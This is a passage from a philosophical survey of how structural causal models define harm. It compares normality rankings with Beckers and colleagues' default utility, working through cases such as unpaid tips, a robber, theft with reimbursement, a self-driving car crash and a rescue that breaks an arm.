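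Each participant rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The equation treats them alike, since either would have prevented the problem by not taking a pen. The ranking explains the difference, because a world in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one in which only the professor does.

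Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose (2010) repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7. They also tested a version in which professors were allowed to take pens. The table adds 4 to Knobe and Fraser's averages to put them on the same scale, though participants may not use differently labelled scales in the same way.

| Experiment | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professors not allowed | 6.2 | 2.8 |
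| Sytsma and colleagues, professors not allowed | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professors allowed | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The difference in the repeated experiment was statistically significant, but less than half as large as in the original. The professor's average was close to 4, the middle of the scale, so participants as a group did not clearly agree that the professor caused the problem. The assistant's rating rose by about one point when the professor stopped breaking a rule, although the assistant did nothing different. This supports Halpern and Hitchcock's view that people grade causes against each other.

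Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017) proposed a model that predicts this pattern, in which people imagine alternatives at random but imagine normal events more often. If people imagine that an event did not happen, they ask whether the outcome depended on it. If they imagine that it did happen, they ask whether it would still have led to the outcome if other things had varied. Let *p* be the chance that someone imagines the event happening, and *q* the chance that they imagine a second event happening. When the outcome needs both events, the first event's strength as a cause is (1 − *p*) + *pq*.

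Suppose *p* is 0.2 for the professor, who breaks a rule, and *q* is 0.8 for the assistant. The professor's causal strength is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the assistant's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the rule let both take pens, *p* would also be 0.8, and each would have a strength of 0.84. Changing the rule for professors therefore raises the assistant's strength from 0.36 to 0.84.

When both events happen and either would have been enough, the model gives the first event a strength of *p*, so the more *normal* event is the stronger cause. Icard and colleagues found this reversal in their experiments. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking does not predict it. Their ranking builds on the 2005 definition of causation, under which the two events share a witness, a world in which neither happens, and so get the same grade. Under the modified definition, neither event is a cause by itself. If the finding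 carried over to the two attackers who shoot a man simultaneously, people would regard the shot that broke more norms as less of a cause. A court is very unlikely to want a definition of harm that matches this judgment.

Participants in these experiments judged what caused a problem or an outcome, so the results bear only indirectly on harm. Participants may also have been judging blame. Halpern's survey *Actual Causality* cites evidence that people conflate responsibility with blame. Richens and colleagues also mention that psychologists have found people attribute harm more readily when someone causes it directly than when it is a side effect. Directness might explain the different reactions to the heart attack and the officer, which normality does not explain.

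### Can better models replace the ranking?

The best-known critics of normality rankings are Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*. They make three objections, which Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, sets out and answers in part:

- The ranking is unnecessary, because a better choice of variables would remove the problem cases.
- It is unclear, because it mixes standards that can conflict. In an otherwise precise theory, it comes "close to a free parameter".
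- It misdescribes people's psychology. Their concept of causation is free of norms, and the experiments show biases that interfere with its use.

Halpern concedes much of the complaint that the normality ranking is a free parameter. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that a modeller can make any claim about actual causation false by ranking the actual world above every world that could serve as a witness. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can defend and criticize rankings on rational grounds, and that a lawyer who relied on one would have to argue for it. They also deny that actual causation was supposed to be objective. In their view, the equations describe objective facts once someone has chosen suitable variables, while claims about actual causation serve a more specialized purpose.

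Hitchcock and Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that people don't need the concept of actual causation for prediction or rational deliberation, but use it to pick out what to correct. It makes sense to correct the professor's behaviour rather than the assistant's. If this is right, sensitivity to norms is part of using the concept well, not a bias. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee use the term "egalitarian" for the opposing view that everything an outcome depends on is equally a cause of it, including the electricity that powers a laptop when someone sends an email. Blanchard (2021), in *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, regards it as an empirical question how much normality contributes to people's judgments about absences, compared with factors such as the stability of the causal relationship.

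Hitchcock and Knobe's defence is less persuasive for harm. A person who asks what harmed a patient may want to know whom to compensate or how to treat the injury, rather than whose behaviour to correct. A normal event can matter as much as an abnormal one for those purposes.

Blanchard and Schaffer would exclude the Queen through the choice of variables, without a normality ranking. Their rule is that a model should contain only possibilities that people take seriously, so the Queen gets no variable and cannot be a cause. Fischer objects that this only moves the norms to another part of the model. Someone who eccentrically believes that the Queen, not the gardener, is in charge of the flowers would leave out the gardener, and their bias would then affect the model itself as well as the verdict.

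Better variables help more with another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples. An assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote. The equations have the same form as those for the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, so under the modified definition the antidote is part of what caused the victim to survive. That seems wrong, since there was no poison for it to act on. Halpern and Hitchcock can exclude the antidote with their ranking, but they suggest that it may be better to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralized any poison. If we hold fixed that it did not, the victim's survival depends only on the assassin's decision, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause. This solution requires no judgment about what is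 normal, because the new variable only represents whether a chemical reaction occurred.

Neither kind of adjustment stops the officer on the bank from counting as a cause. People take seriously the possibility that he attempts a rescue and the possibility that the first sharpshooter does not fire. They doubt the combination, but a rule about which values to include cannot exclude a combination of values. The same problem arises for Batman, since the absence of a heart attack and the absence of a killing by cannonball are each ordinary. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald thinks Blanchard and Schaffer leave central questions unanswered and proposes a further requirement on models, "Evident Mediation", which is meant to solve the isomorphism problem without norms.

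Other philosophers have kept norms and tied them more closely to the theory. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, distinguishes default states from departures from them and uses the distinction to decide which sequences of events count as causal processes. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, gives two constraints under which the equations and the ranking can be treated as parts of a single structure. Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations and the ranking separate. Their ranking determines which of the worlds resulting from an intervention can support a causal claim, but it never affects what would have happened under that intervention.

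Fischer's own argument for rankings is that separating norms from the causal equations helps people who disagree. If two people accept the same equations, they can show that their dispute is about norms. They may instead discover that they disagree about the equations. Fischer's example is a 2017 report by Frontex, the European border agency, which linked rising deaths in the central Mediterranean to rescue missions near the Libyan coast. According to Frontex, the missions encouraged more crossings and allowed smugglers to use more dangerous boats. Fischer thinks the criticism by the research group Forensic Oceanography is most naturally read as an attack on Frontex's assumptions about the causal model. No ranking could settle that part of the dispute, but keeping norms out of the choice of variables would make it easier to see what the two sides disagreed about.

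## The default utility: separating harm from failing to benefit

In Bradley's golf clubs case, which is simpler than those of the officer and the Queen, Batman considers giving Robin a set of clubs but decides to keep them. Beckers and colleagues say that Batman doesn't harm Robin, and they get this result from the default utility without a normality ranking.

### The clubs and the tip

Let *G* be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if he keeps them, and let *O* be 1 if Robin gets them and 0 if he doesn't. The only equation is *O* = *G*. Suppose having the clubs has a utility of 1 and not having them 0. Batman keeps them, so *G* = 0 and *O* = 0.

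H2 holds because Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs. The counterfactual test checks only this condition, so it counts Batman's decision as a harm. But nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to expect any clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default to his utility without them, d = 0. Robin's actual utility is not below this default, so H1 fails.

Now suppose that Batman is a professional golfer and Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years. Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs at the start of every season, but this year he doesn't. The equation and the utilities are the same as before, but the default is now plausibly that Robin receives the clubs. With d = 1, H1 holds and Batman harms Robin.

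Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a case in which Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. Waiters in the United States depend on tips for much of their income and almost always get them, while waiters in much of Europe would not expect a tip.

| Case | Actual utility | Default | H1 | H2 | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the clubs | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
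| Batman gives his caddy no clubs this season | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batman leaves no tip in the US | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batman leaves no tip in Europe | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No |

Any default above 0 would give the same verdicts as a default of 1, because when there are only two outcomes, the default determines only whether the worse one falls below it.

With more outcomes, the default and the contrast each limit what counts as harm. In an example from the companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is 20%, but she has only $5 and can tip only in cash. If she leaves all $5, the waiter ends up below the default, but she could not have left more, so H2 fails and she does no harm. If she leaves $1, she harms him. If she had $30, she could leave $20 without harming him, even though he would prefer $30. People therefore do no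 harm merely by being less generous than they could be (H1) or by failing to do the impossible (H2).

The companion paper also allows the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present costing between $15 and $20, a guest who spends less harms the child, a guest who spends more benefits the child, and a guest who spends an amount within the range does neither.

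### What can set the default

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. In their examples, they base it on custom, on what someone has come to expect or is entitled to, or on a person's health. These considerations often support the same default, as they do for the caddy, but they can conflict.

Richens and colleagues describe a customer, Bob, who has paid for a set of golf clubs that the shop's clerk then fails to give him. Bob both expects the clubs and is entitled to them. If the shop were notorious for cheating its customers, he would still be entitled to the clubs, but nobody would expect him to get them. Immerman draws a similar distinction in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* when he asks what would make a point of comparison neutral. On a descriptive answer, the neutral point is what happens when one person does nothing to another.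 On a moral answer, it might be the "moral minimum", in which people meet their obligations and do nothing more.

Custom is a poor guide to the default when the custom is unfair. Suppose an employer has withheld overtime pay for so long that the staff no longer expect it. Withholding it again this month harms nobody if custom sets the default, but it harms all of them if entitlement does. Yet entitlement alone would make it harder to explain why not tipping in America counts as harm, since a tip is in principle voluntary.

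A person's previous well-being is another possible default. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings arguably harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state. To count this theft as a harm, we must set the default above the half that remains, and what the winner had just before the theft is an obvious choice.

But previous well-being can also lower the default. In another example from the companion paper, a doctor can give a patient a drug that keeps the disease stable, with a utility of ½, or operate, which will probably cure the patient completely but could be fatal. If the default is normal health, prescribing the drug harms any patient whom the operation would have cured. But if the patient is used to living on the drug, Beckers and colleagues find a default of ½ reasonable, and under that default the drug does no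 harm. The lower default suits a patient who is content with the treatment better than one who has merely given up hope of a cure.

Beckers and colleagues give an example of forced organ donation. Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. The hospital could save all five by killing him. They take the default to be that Billy and the patients continue in their current state of health, and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him and that leaving him alone harms nobody.

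The second half of this conclusion doesn't follow. The five patients will die without transplants, and being dead is presumably worse for them than their current health, so H1 holds. H2 holds too, because they would have lived if the hospital had taken Billy's organs. By the definition, the hospital therefore harms all five by leaving Billy alone. To avoid this, we would have to set their default as low as dying of their diseases. But then a surgeon who let a suitable donated liver go to waste would not harm the patient who needed it. The natural way to separate the two cases is that the patient has a claim to the donated liver but not to Billy's, and this bases the default on entitlement rather than current health.

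### Euthanasia and the missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues also use the default to represent disagreements about harm. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor who euthanizes a patient in great pain harms the patient. On the paper's analysis, they disagree about the appropriate default.

This works only in some models. Suppose the doctor can either end the patient's life or let the patient live on in pain. If death is better for the patient, H2 fails, and euthanasia is not a harm whatever the default is. If living on is better, H2 holds, and one can deny the harm only by setting the default no higher than the utility of death. Few people who think living on is better would accept such a low default. So in this model, the two sides disagree mainly about utilities.

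The default matters if the doctor has a third option that would be best for the patient, such as relieving the pain without shortening life. H2 then holds. Someone who takes a comfortable life as the default will say that the doctor harmed the patient, while someone who thinks such a patient can expect no more than a peaceful death will take that as the default and say that the doctor did not.

The hospital whose software missed an operable tumour faces a similar difficulty. The patient died, so if death has a utility of 0, the hospital can make H1 fail only by setting the default at 0. Using the average result of its policy as the default would not help, because if nine in ten such patients survive, that average is 0.9, far above the patient's utility of 0.

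The hospital argues that we should consider only outcomes possible under its policy. This argument limits the alternatives in the causal model by leaving out the option of having a human read the scan. If the software would have missed this tumour every time, no alternative in the model saves the patient, and H2 fails. The hospital could then accept the family's default and still deny that it did harm.

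### Comparing with how things were before

Zhou would apply the same standard in every case, on which an event harms people if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. The original golf clubs example then needs no special treatment, because Robin has no clubs either before or after Batman's decision.

But the account seems to treat the caddy and the American waiter alike, since neither is worse off than he was just before Batman disappointed him. One could count the caddy as harmed by comparing him with how he was a year ago, when he had just received new clubs, but then one would have to choose the moment of comparison, much as one has to choose d. The customer who paid in advance is also a problem, since he has no clubs before or after the clerk's refusal. In *What it means to suffer harm*, Zhou replies to the general worry that people can suffer harm without becoming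 worse off than they were.

Immerman says one attraction of the simplest before-and-after view is that it doesn't require asking what would have happened otherwise. But he rejects it because of cases like a treatment that slows a patient's worsening disease without stopping it. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, yet the treatment helped. Zhou's version avoids this problem by requiring that the event *cause* the worsening.

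Immerman objects to the causal version with a case in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, skinning the pedestrian's knee. According to Immerman, the push causes the pedestrian to be worse off than before but does no harm, all things considered. The objection has less force against Zhou, whose account concerns harm in some respect rather than harm on balance. Zhou can say that the push harmed the pedestrian's knee but benefited the pedestrian overall.

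Beckers and colleagues' definition can come close to Zhou's if we always set d at the person's previous level of well-being. The patient in slow decline then meets H1 but not H2, because going untreated would have been worse. The two accounts can still differ if the doctor had a better drug that would have slowed the decline even more. In that case H2 holds and choosing the weaker drug counts as a harm, although it is hard to say that the weaker drug caused the decline.

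Another option is to accept more than one standard. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* proposes that a person suffers harm if and only if they are worse off or badly off, so the lottery winner counts as harmed because they are worse off. Beckers and colleagues instead require both a low outcome and a better alternative, so they have to raise the default to reach the same verdict.

### The robber

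Richens and colleagues constructed a version of the golf clubs case in which the default seems to give the wrong answer. Beckers and colleagues retell it with Batman and Robin. Batman has no obligation to give Robin his clubs, and he keeps them. Unknown to him, Eve is planning to rob Robin, but she wouldn't dare if Robin were holding a golf club. Robin has no club, so Eve robs him.

The outcome must cover both the robbery and the clubs. Suppose the three relevant outcomes have these utilities:

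- Eve robs Robin, who has no clubs: 0
- There is no robbery, and Robin has no clubs: ½
- There is no robbery, and Robin has the clubs: 1

The natural default is ½, since Robin can expect nobody to rob him but can't expect anyone to give him clubs. The actual utility is 0, so H1 holds. If Batman had given him the clubs, there would have been no robbery, so H2 also holds. Batman therefore harmed Robin under the definition. Richens and colleagues think that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin, as in the original story.

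No other default would help. H1 depends only on how the person ends up, and Batman's decision and Eve's robbery lead to the same outcome for Robin. Any default high enough for Eve's robbery to be a harm is therefore also high enough for Batman's decision to meet H1.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues defend the verdict by arguing that causing Robin to go without golf clubs is very different from causing him to be robbed. The default is the same in both stories, but only the robbery takes Robin below it. The verdict does not imply that Batman is to blame, because they treat harm as morally neutral. If harm were not morally neutral, they argue, we would need separate definitions of it for natural events and human actions. They think Richens and colleagues confuse judgments about harm with judgments about blame.

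A person can be more to blame without having done more harm. If Batman had known of Eve's plan and had promised to lend Robin a club that day, he would be much more to blame, but Robin would be no worse off. To check whether blame also explains people's reluctance to say that Batman harmed Robin, we can replace Batman's role with an accident. Suppose Batman had posted the clubs, but a fallen tree delayed the van, so Eve found Robin without a club. Nobody would blame the tree, yet it still sounds odd to say that the tree harmed Robin. This suggests that the oddness comes partly from how indirectly the tree led to the robbery.

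Anyone else who owned a golf club and could have given it to Robin was in the same position as Batman, so if the model has a variable for each of them, the definition implies that they all harmed Robin too. Calling harm morally neutral makes this easier to accept, but it also makes the claim that someone harmed Robin much less informative.

### Theft and reimbursement

In another counterexample by Richens and colleagues, H1 seems to rule out a real harm. Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $*K*. His colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $*K*, so he ends up with $1 again.

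Suppose Bob's utility equals the number of dollars he has. H2 holds, because if we hold Eve's gift fixed and remove the theft, he has 1 + *K* dollars. But the obvious default is the $1 he started with, and he still has that, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. Richens and colleagues object that stealing from people harms them whether or not someone else reimburses them. To get this result from H1, we would have to set the default above $1, which is more than Bob started with. For the amount of harm to equal the amount stolen, the default would have to be at least 1 + *K*, so it would depend on how much Alice stole.

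Beckers and colleagues reply that the objection makes sense only if "harm" is a moral term closely related to "blame". This reply is less convincing than the one about the robber. Suppose a hailstorm smashes a gardener's greenhouse, and a neighbour pays for the repairs. Nobody is to blame, but it is natural to say the storm harmed the gardener and the neighbour made up for it.

They could give a better answer by distinguishing periods of time. The theft harmed Bob if *O* is what he has before Eve's gift, because he is then below the default, but not if *O* is what he has at the end of the day. Both can be true, as with the accident that led to the bionic legs. This answer explains why Eve's gift counts as reimbursement, since there was a loss to make up for, and it doesn't require a strange default. It works less well if Bob gets the money back before he could have spent it, but then it is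 also less clear that the theft harmed him, as opposed to wronging him.

### Default utility and normality

The default utility and the normality ranking can both depend on custom, expectations and duties, so they are easy to confuse. The default utility is a standard for outcomes, and H1 is met only if the person's outcome has a utility below it. The normality ranking compares whole situations, and under Halpern and Hitchcock's threshold a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

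Adding the threshold to H2 would reverse the verdict on Batman in the robber case. The actual situation has a robbery and no gift, while the witness for Batman's causing the harm has a gift and no robbery. Suppose that giving away one's golf clubs is less normal than keeping them, and that a robbery is less normal than no robbery. Each situation is then more normal than the other in one respect, so the two are incomparable, the witness fails, and Batman did not harm Robin. Eve still did, because a situation with no gift and no robbery is more normal than what happened. The ranking distinguishes Batman from Eve because it depends on what each of them did, which is not a factor in H1.

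The threshold could replace H1 in the four cases of the clubs and the tip. Giving clubs to a friend for no particular reason is unusual, but Batman always gives them to the caddy. Similarly, tipping is unusual in Europe but usual in the US. Other cases show that the threshold and H1 are not interchangeable.

| Case | Harm with the default (H1 and H2)? | Harm with the threshold in place of H1? |
|---|---|---|
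| Batman keeps the clubs | No | No |
| Batman gives his caddy no clubs this season | Yes | Yes |
| Batman leaves no tip in the US | Yes | Yes |
| Batman leaves no tip in Europe | No | No |
| Batman keeps the clubs and Eve robs Robin | Yes | No |
| A canteen's usual lunch kills a guest with an unknown allergy | Yes | No |
| A thief steals half of a lottery jackpot | Only if the default is above half the jackpot | Yes |

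The threshold seems to work better for the robber and the thief but worse for the lunch, which plainly harmed the guest. Using both tools together would imply that Batman did no harm, but it would also wrongly imply that the canteen's food did none.

Adding the threshold would also make it harder to claim that harm is morally neutral. If Batman had a duty to give Robin the clubs, giving them would be the more normal act, and keeping them would again count as harm. Harm would then depend on people's duties, which is close to what Richens and colleagues wanted.

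But norms already affect the published definition through the default. Beckers and colleagues defend their verdict on the original golf clubs by saying that Robin isn't entitled to expect clubs. So their claim of neutrality holds only once someone has set the default. After that, whether an event harmed Robin doesn't depend on whether anyone behaved badly. The same standard can apply to a flood that destroys the caddy's new clubs and to an employer who never buys them.

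### Does a free default only move the dispute?

The default can be set in many ways. Richens and colleagues object that it is sometimes hard to interpret or to choose in advance, except by picking whatever value gives the desired verdict. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as a merit. They think reasonable people can disagree about the default and so reach different conclusions about harm, and that anyone who says an event harmed someone has to justify the default they used.

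The choice of default is partly constrained. H2 does not mention the default, so no value of d can make the cannonball harm Batman after his heart has stopped. If one outcome falls below the default, every worse outcome for the same person in the same context does too. The robber case is a problem for the definition because no default gives the verdict that Richens and colleagues want. A modeller can fit the default to a single verdict, but has much less freedom when several verdicts concern the same person and outcome.

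The definition therefore narrows some disputes, even if it doesn't settle them. An American and a European who argue about an unpaid tip can agree on the equation and the utilities and differ only about what a waiter should expect. But the medical cases show that we can't assume a dispute is about the default. The hospital's case depended on the alternatives, and the argument about euthanasia was largely about utilities.

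Philosophers disagree about whether we can say simply that an act harmed someone. Alastair Norcross holds that the correct account of harm supports only comparisons, such as that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* criticizes this view and defends the standard account, which allows the unqualified statement. Beckers and colleagues' definition gives a yes or no answer, but only after someone has supplied a default. If every default were as good as any other, the answer would be relative in much the way Norcross proposes. To say without qualification that Batman harmed the waiter, one has to argue that the American default is the right one for that restaurant.

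A regulator would also need to choose a default before an accident happens, and the definition provides no method for choosing one. In the 2026 revision of their companion paper, Beckers and colleagues call for empirical and philosophical work on what determines the default. They also cite an experiment as evidence that people already use a default that depends on context.

In that experiment, reported in *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference*, Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 21 people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble with an equal chance of double that amount or nothing. The sure amounts ranged from £1 to £5 in some blocks of trials and from £2 to £6 in others, and participants knew the range before each block began. A sure £3 was therefore larger relative to the other amounts in the first context than in the second, although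 the choice itself was identical.

On average, people gambled equally often in both contexts. The effect appeared only when Rigoli and colleagues took individual tastes into account. People who gambled more as the stakes rose also gambled more on a given amount when it was large for its context, and people who preferred to gamble on small stakes did the opposite. The best-fitting model subtracted a fixed sum from every amount in the high-value context. *Risk preference and choice stochasticity during decisions for other people* cites several other studies by Rigoli and co-authors that found the same pattern.

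Rigoli and colleagues concluded that context changes how much value people assign to an amount. Beckers and colleagues argue that a lower default in the low-value context can explain the results just as easily, and they suggest experiments to distinguish the two explanations. But a default can't be the whole explanation, because participants chose the gamble in about half of the trials. If utility is proportional to money, a person who cared only about avoiding harm would never have a reason to prefer the gamble. With a default of £3, for example, a sure £3 carries no risk of falling short, while the gamble pays nothing half the time.

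The participants were also choosing money for themselves, and nobody asked them whether anyone had been harmed. The experiment supports the idea that people judge amounts against a standard that shifts with context, but it provides little evidence about whether that standard separates harming from failing to benefit. A more direct test would be to tell different groups about the same customer who left no tip, vary only how often customers in that town tip, and ask whether the customer harmed the waiter.

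## Actions that prevent something worse, and choices with several options

In the golf club and tip examples, the alternative would have been better than what happened, so H3 held automatically. H3 matters when an action leaves someone badly off but prevents something worse. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with an example of a self-driving car, and their verdict depends on which options the car had.

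### The car that hits the fence

An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. Because the manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react to an alert, the software steers into the safety fence instead of alerting the driver, Bob. The crash injures him, but much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. In 2022, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended making manufacturers, not drivers, legally responsible when self-driving cars crash, so a manufacturer might have to answer Bob's claim that the car harmed him.

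The model has these variables:

- *C* is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead;
- *F* is 1 if the software steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing;
- *FH* is 1 if the car hits the fence;
- *CH* is 1 if the car hits the stationary car;
- *O* is Bob's condition, with a utility of 0.5 for the injury from the fence, 0 for the injury from a collision and 1 for no injury.

The equations are:

*F* = *C*

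*FH* = *F*

*CH* = *C* ∧ ¬*FH*

The last equation has the same form as the one for the cannonball that would have killed Batman, because hitting the fence preempts the collision. But here the collision would have been worse than hitting the fence.

| Change | Held fixed | Does the car hit the stationary car? | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | 0.5 |
| *F* = 0 | Nothing | Yes | 0 |
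| *F* = 0 | *CH* = 0 | No | 1 |

If the default is no injury, H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. The last row shows that H2 holds too, so steering into the fence harmed Bob. H3 fails because Bob would have been worse off if the software had done nothing (the middle row), so the harm was not strict.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that there is any harm in a case with this structure. They also think that Bontly's contrastive account implies the same, because they see no contrastive causation in the case. Beckers and colleagues reply that there is contrastive causation, since steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused Bob to be mildly injured rather than unhurt.

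They also point out that whenever an action harms someone but does not strictly harm them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. If H3 fails, the alternative leaves the person even further below the default, so switching from it to the original action would be an improvement. If the car had driven straight on, doing nothing would have strictly harmed Bob. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its policy harmed him and still argue that the policy was justified.

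### Was alerting the driver an option?

Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again, and nobody would have hit anything. To represent this, we give *F* a third value, 2, for alerting him, and change the equation for *CH* so that the car hits the stationary car only if *C* = 1 and *F* = 0. If we set *F* to 2, Bob is unhurt, and we don't need to hold any other variable fixed. H2 and H3 both hold for this alternative, so steering into the fence strictly harmed him. Doing nothing still fails H3, but the definition requires only one alternative that satisfies both conditions.

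Beckers and colleagues conclude that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether *F* has two values or three. But this assumes Bob is right that he could have avoided a collision after an alert. If he is wrong, adding the alert to the model changes nothing, because both alternatives lead to a utility of 0. So the two sides may disagree about whether to count an alert as an option, about what Bob could have done in eight seconds, or about both. Tests in a driving simulator could help with only the second question.

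The manufacturer can truthfully say that its software had only two options in such an emergency, but the manufacturer chose those options. If the model can include only the options that the designers built in, a company could protect itself against findings of strict harm by building in fewer.

One way to prevent this is to treat the design decision as an event. Let *M* be 1 if the manufacturer allows alerts at short notice and 0 if it does not, and suppose that the software would have alerted Bob if *M* had been 1. If Bob is right about his driving, he would then have been unhurt. The manufacturer's decision therefore strictly harmed him, even if steering into the fence did not. The same approach applies to the hospital that wanted to consider only outcomes possible under its policy, since adopting the policy was also an event with alternatives.

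These models leave out the people in the oncoming lane because *O* describes only Bob's condition. Assessing harm to them would require separate outcome variables. The danger to them might justify the manufacturer's decision, but it would not change whether that decision harmed Bob.

Adding an option can turn a harmless event into a harm, or a harm into a strict harm. It can't do the reverse as long as the default and the results of the other options stay the same. People defending an action therefore have a reason to list few alternatives.

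### Betty's broken arm

In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a river. Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking the arm. Shiffrin thinks the rescue harmed Betty, because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues reply that whether it harmed her depends on both Veronica's options and the default utility.

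Suppose that drowning has a utility of 0, surviving with a broken arm 0.9 and surviving unhurt 1.

| Veronica's options in the model | Default utility | Did the rescue harm Betty? |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue, or a rescue that breaks the arm | Any | No |
| The same, plus a rescue that leaves Betty unhurt | 1 | Yes, strictly |
| The same, plus a rescue that leaves Betty unhurt | 0.9 | No |
| The same, plus a rescue that leaves Betty unhurt | 0 | No |

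H2 fails when there are only two options, because the alternative is drowning, but it holds when there is a third, and whether Betty was harmed then depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues consider the utility of drowning a defensible default, since Betty would presumably care only about getting out alive.

A default of 0 is too low, because nothing that happens to Betty in the river could then harm her. Even someone who held her head under water until she drowned would not harm her, because her utility would not be below the default. With a default of 0.9, Veronica still does not harm Betty, and drowning can count as a harm. But a rescuer who broke Betty's arm out of spite would not harm her either, because H1 depends only on how she ends up.

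We can avoid lowering the default by splitting the rescue into two events. Suppose that Veronica first takes hold of either Betty's arm or her coat, and then either pulls her out or lets go. Pulling Betty out did not harm her, because with either hold she would have drowned if Veronica had let go. But if the default is surviving unhurt, taking hold of her arm did harm her, because taking hold of her coat would have left her unhurt. This is probably closer to what most people would say than a single verdict on the whole rescue. It also gives the same answer about the spiteful rescuer's grip as about Veronica's, and the difference between the two rescuers is a matter of blame.

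### Tear gas in one eye

Veronica's likely alternative may have been to leave Betty in the river. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* uses a case in which the likely alternative was a worse attack as a counterexample to the counterfactual comparative account. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman would then have been worse off, so the account seems to imply that the Joker did not harm him.

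Beckers and colleagues use a variable for whether the Joker sprays none, one or both of Batman's eyes. If the default is being unhurt, the Joker harmed Batman by spraying one eye, because he could have left him alone. The harm is strict, and establishing it doesn't require holding anything fixed. The result is the same under their formula for the counterfactual test, where any better alternative is also enough. The model doesn't represent the fact that the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both eyes, because an intervention sets the variable to another value, however unlikely he was to choose it. For Northcott, by contrast, the Joker harmed Batman compared with leaving him alone but not compared with spraying both eyes.

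Without a default, a definition that accepts any better alternative would find too many harms. In another example from *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better one. H2 holds because Robin would have been better off with the better set. But if Robin was not entitled to any clubs, the default is having none, so H1 fails and the gift did not harm him.

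The paper uses a variant of this case against contrastive accounts like Bontly's. In the variant, the better set has two clubs and the other has one. Giving Robin the smaller set rather than no clubs caused him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number. He would have been better off with an even number, since he would then have had the better set. But the even number is zero in the claim about causation and two in the claim about Robin's well-being. H2 blocks this switch, as it did in the argument about Mike's sailboat. If the alternative is giving Robin nothing, he ends up with no clubs, which is worse for him.

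Adding a second potential attacker makes H3 relevant. In the version that Beckers and colleagues take from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, the Joker has only enough gas to spray one of Batman's eyes. The Riddler has his own can of gas and is tempted to spray the other eye, but decides not to. If the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone.

The case is a problem for accounts on which harm depends on whether Batman would have been better off without the *state* that the Joker caused, gas in exactly one eye. In the story, if Batman had not been in that state, it would have been because the Riddler had sprayed the other eye too, so these accounts imply that the Joker did no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead consider what would have happened if the Joker had acted differently, and find that he did harm Batman. They hold fixed that the Riddler did not spray, but they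 don't need to, because he would not have sprayed anyway.

It becomes necessary if we change the story so that the Riddler would have acted in the Joker's place.

| What the Riddler would have done if the Joker had not sprayed | Did the Joker harm Batman? | Was the harm strict? |
|---|---|---|
| Left Batman alone | Yes | Yes |
| Sprayed one eye | Yes | Yes |
| Sprayed both eyes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the Joker spares Batman a worse attack by the Riddler, and the harm is not strict. In the case where the Joker had enough gas for both eyes, he also did less than he would otherwise have done, but the harm was strict. It makes sense to treat the cases differently because the Joker could have simply not attacked Batman in the gas case, whereas he may have had no other way to stop the Riddler.

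### A thief and a shooter

Richens and colleagues describe two cases in which one person's attack prevents a worse one. In the first, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him through a market. Alice sees Eve and steals $1 first. Eve would have stolen all $2, but can't after Alice's theft, because Bob may notice it and call the police. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve and can see only Bob. She shoots him, and he dies painlessly.

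Let *E* be 1 if Eve is present and *A* be 1 if Alice acts. *AB* is 1 if Alice's theft or shot succeeds, and *EB* is 1 if Eve robs or tortures Bob. In both stories the equations are:

*A* = *E*

*AB* = *A*

*EB* = *E* ∧ ¬*AB*

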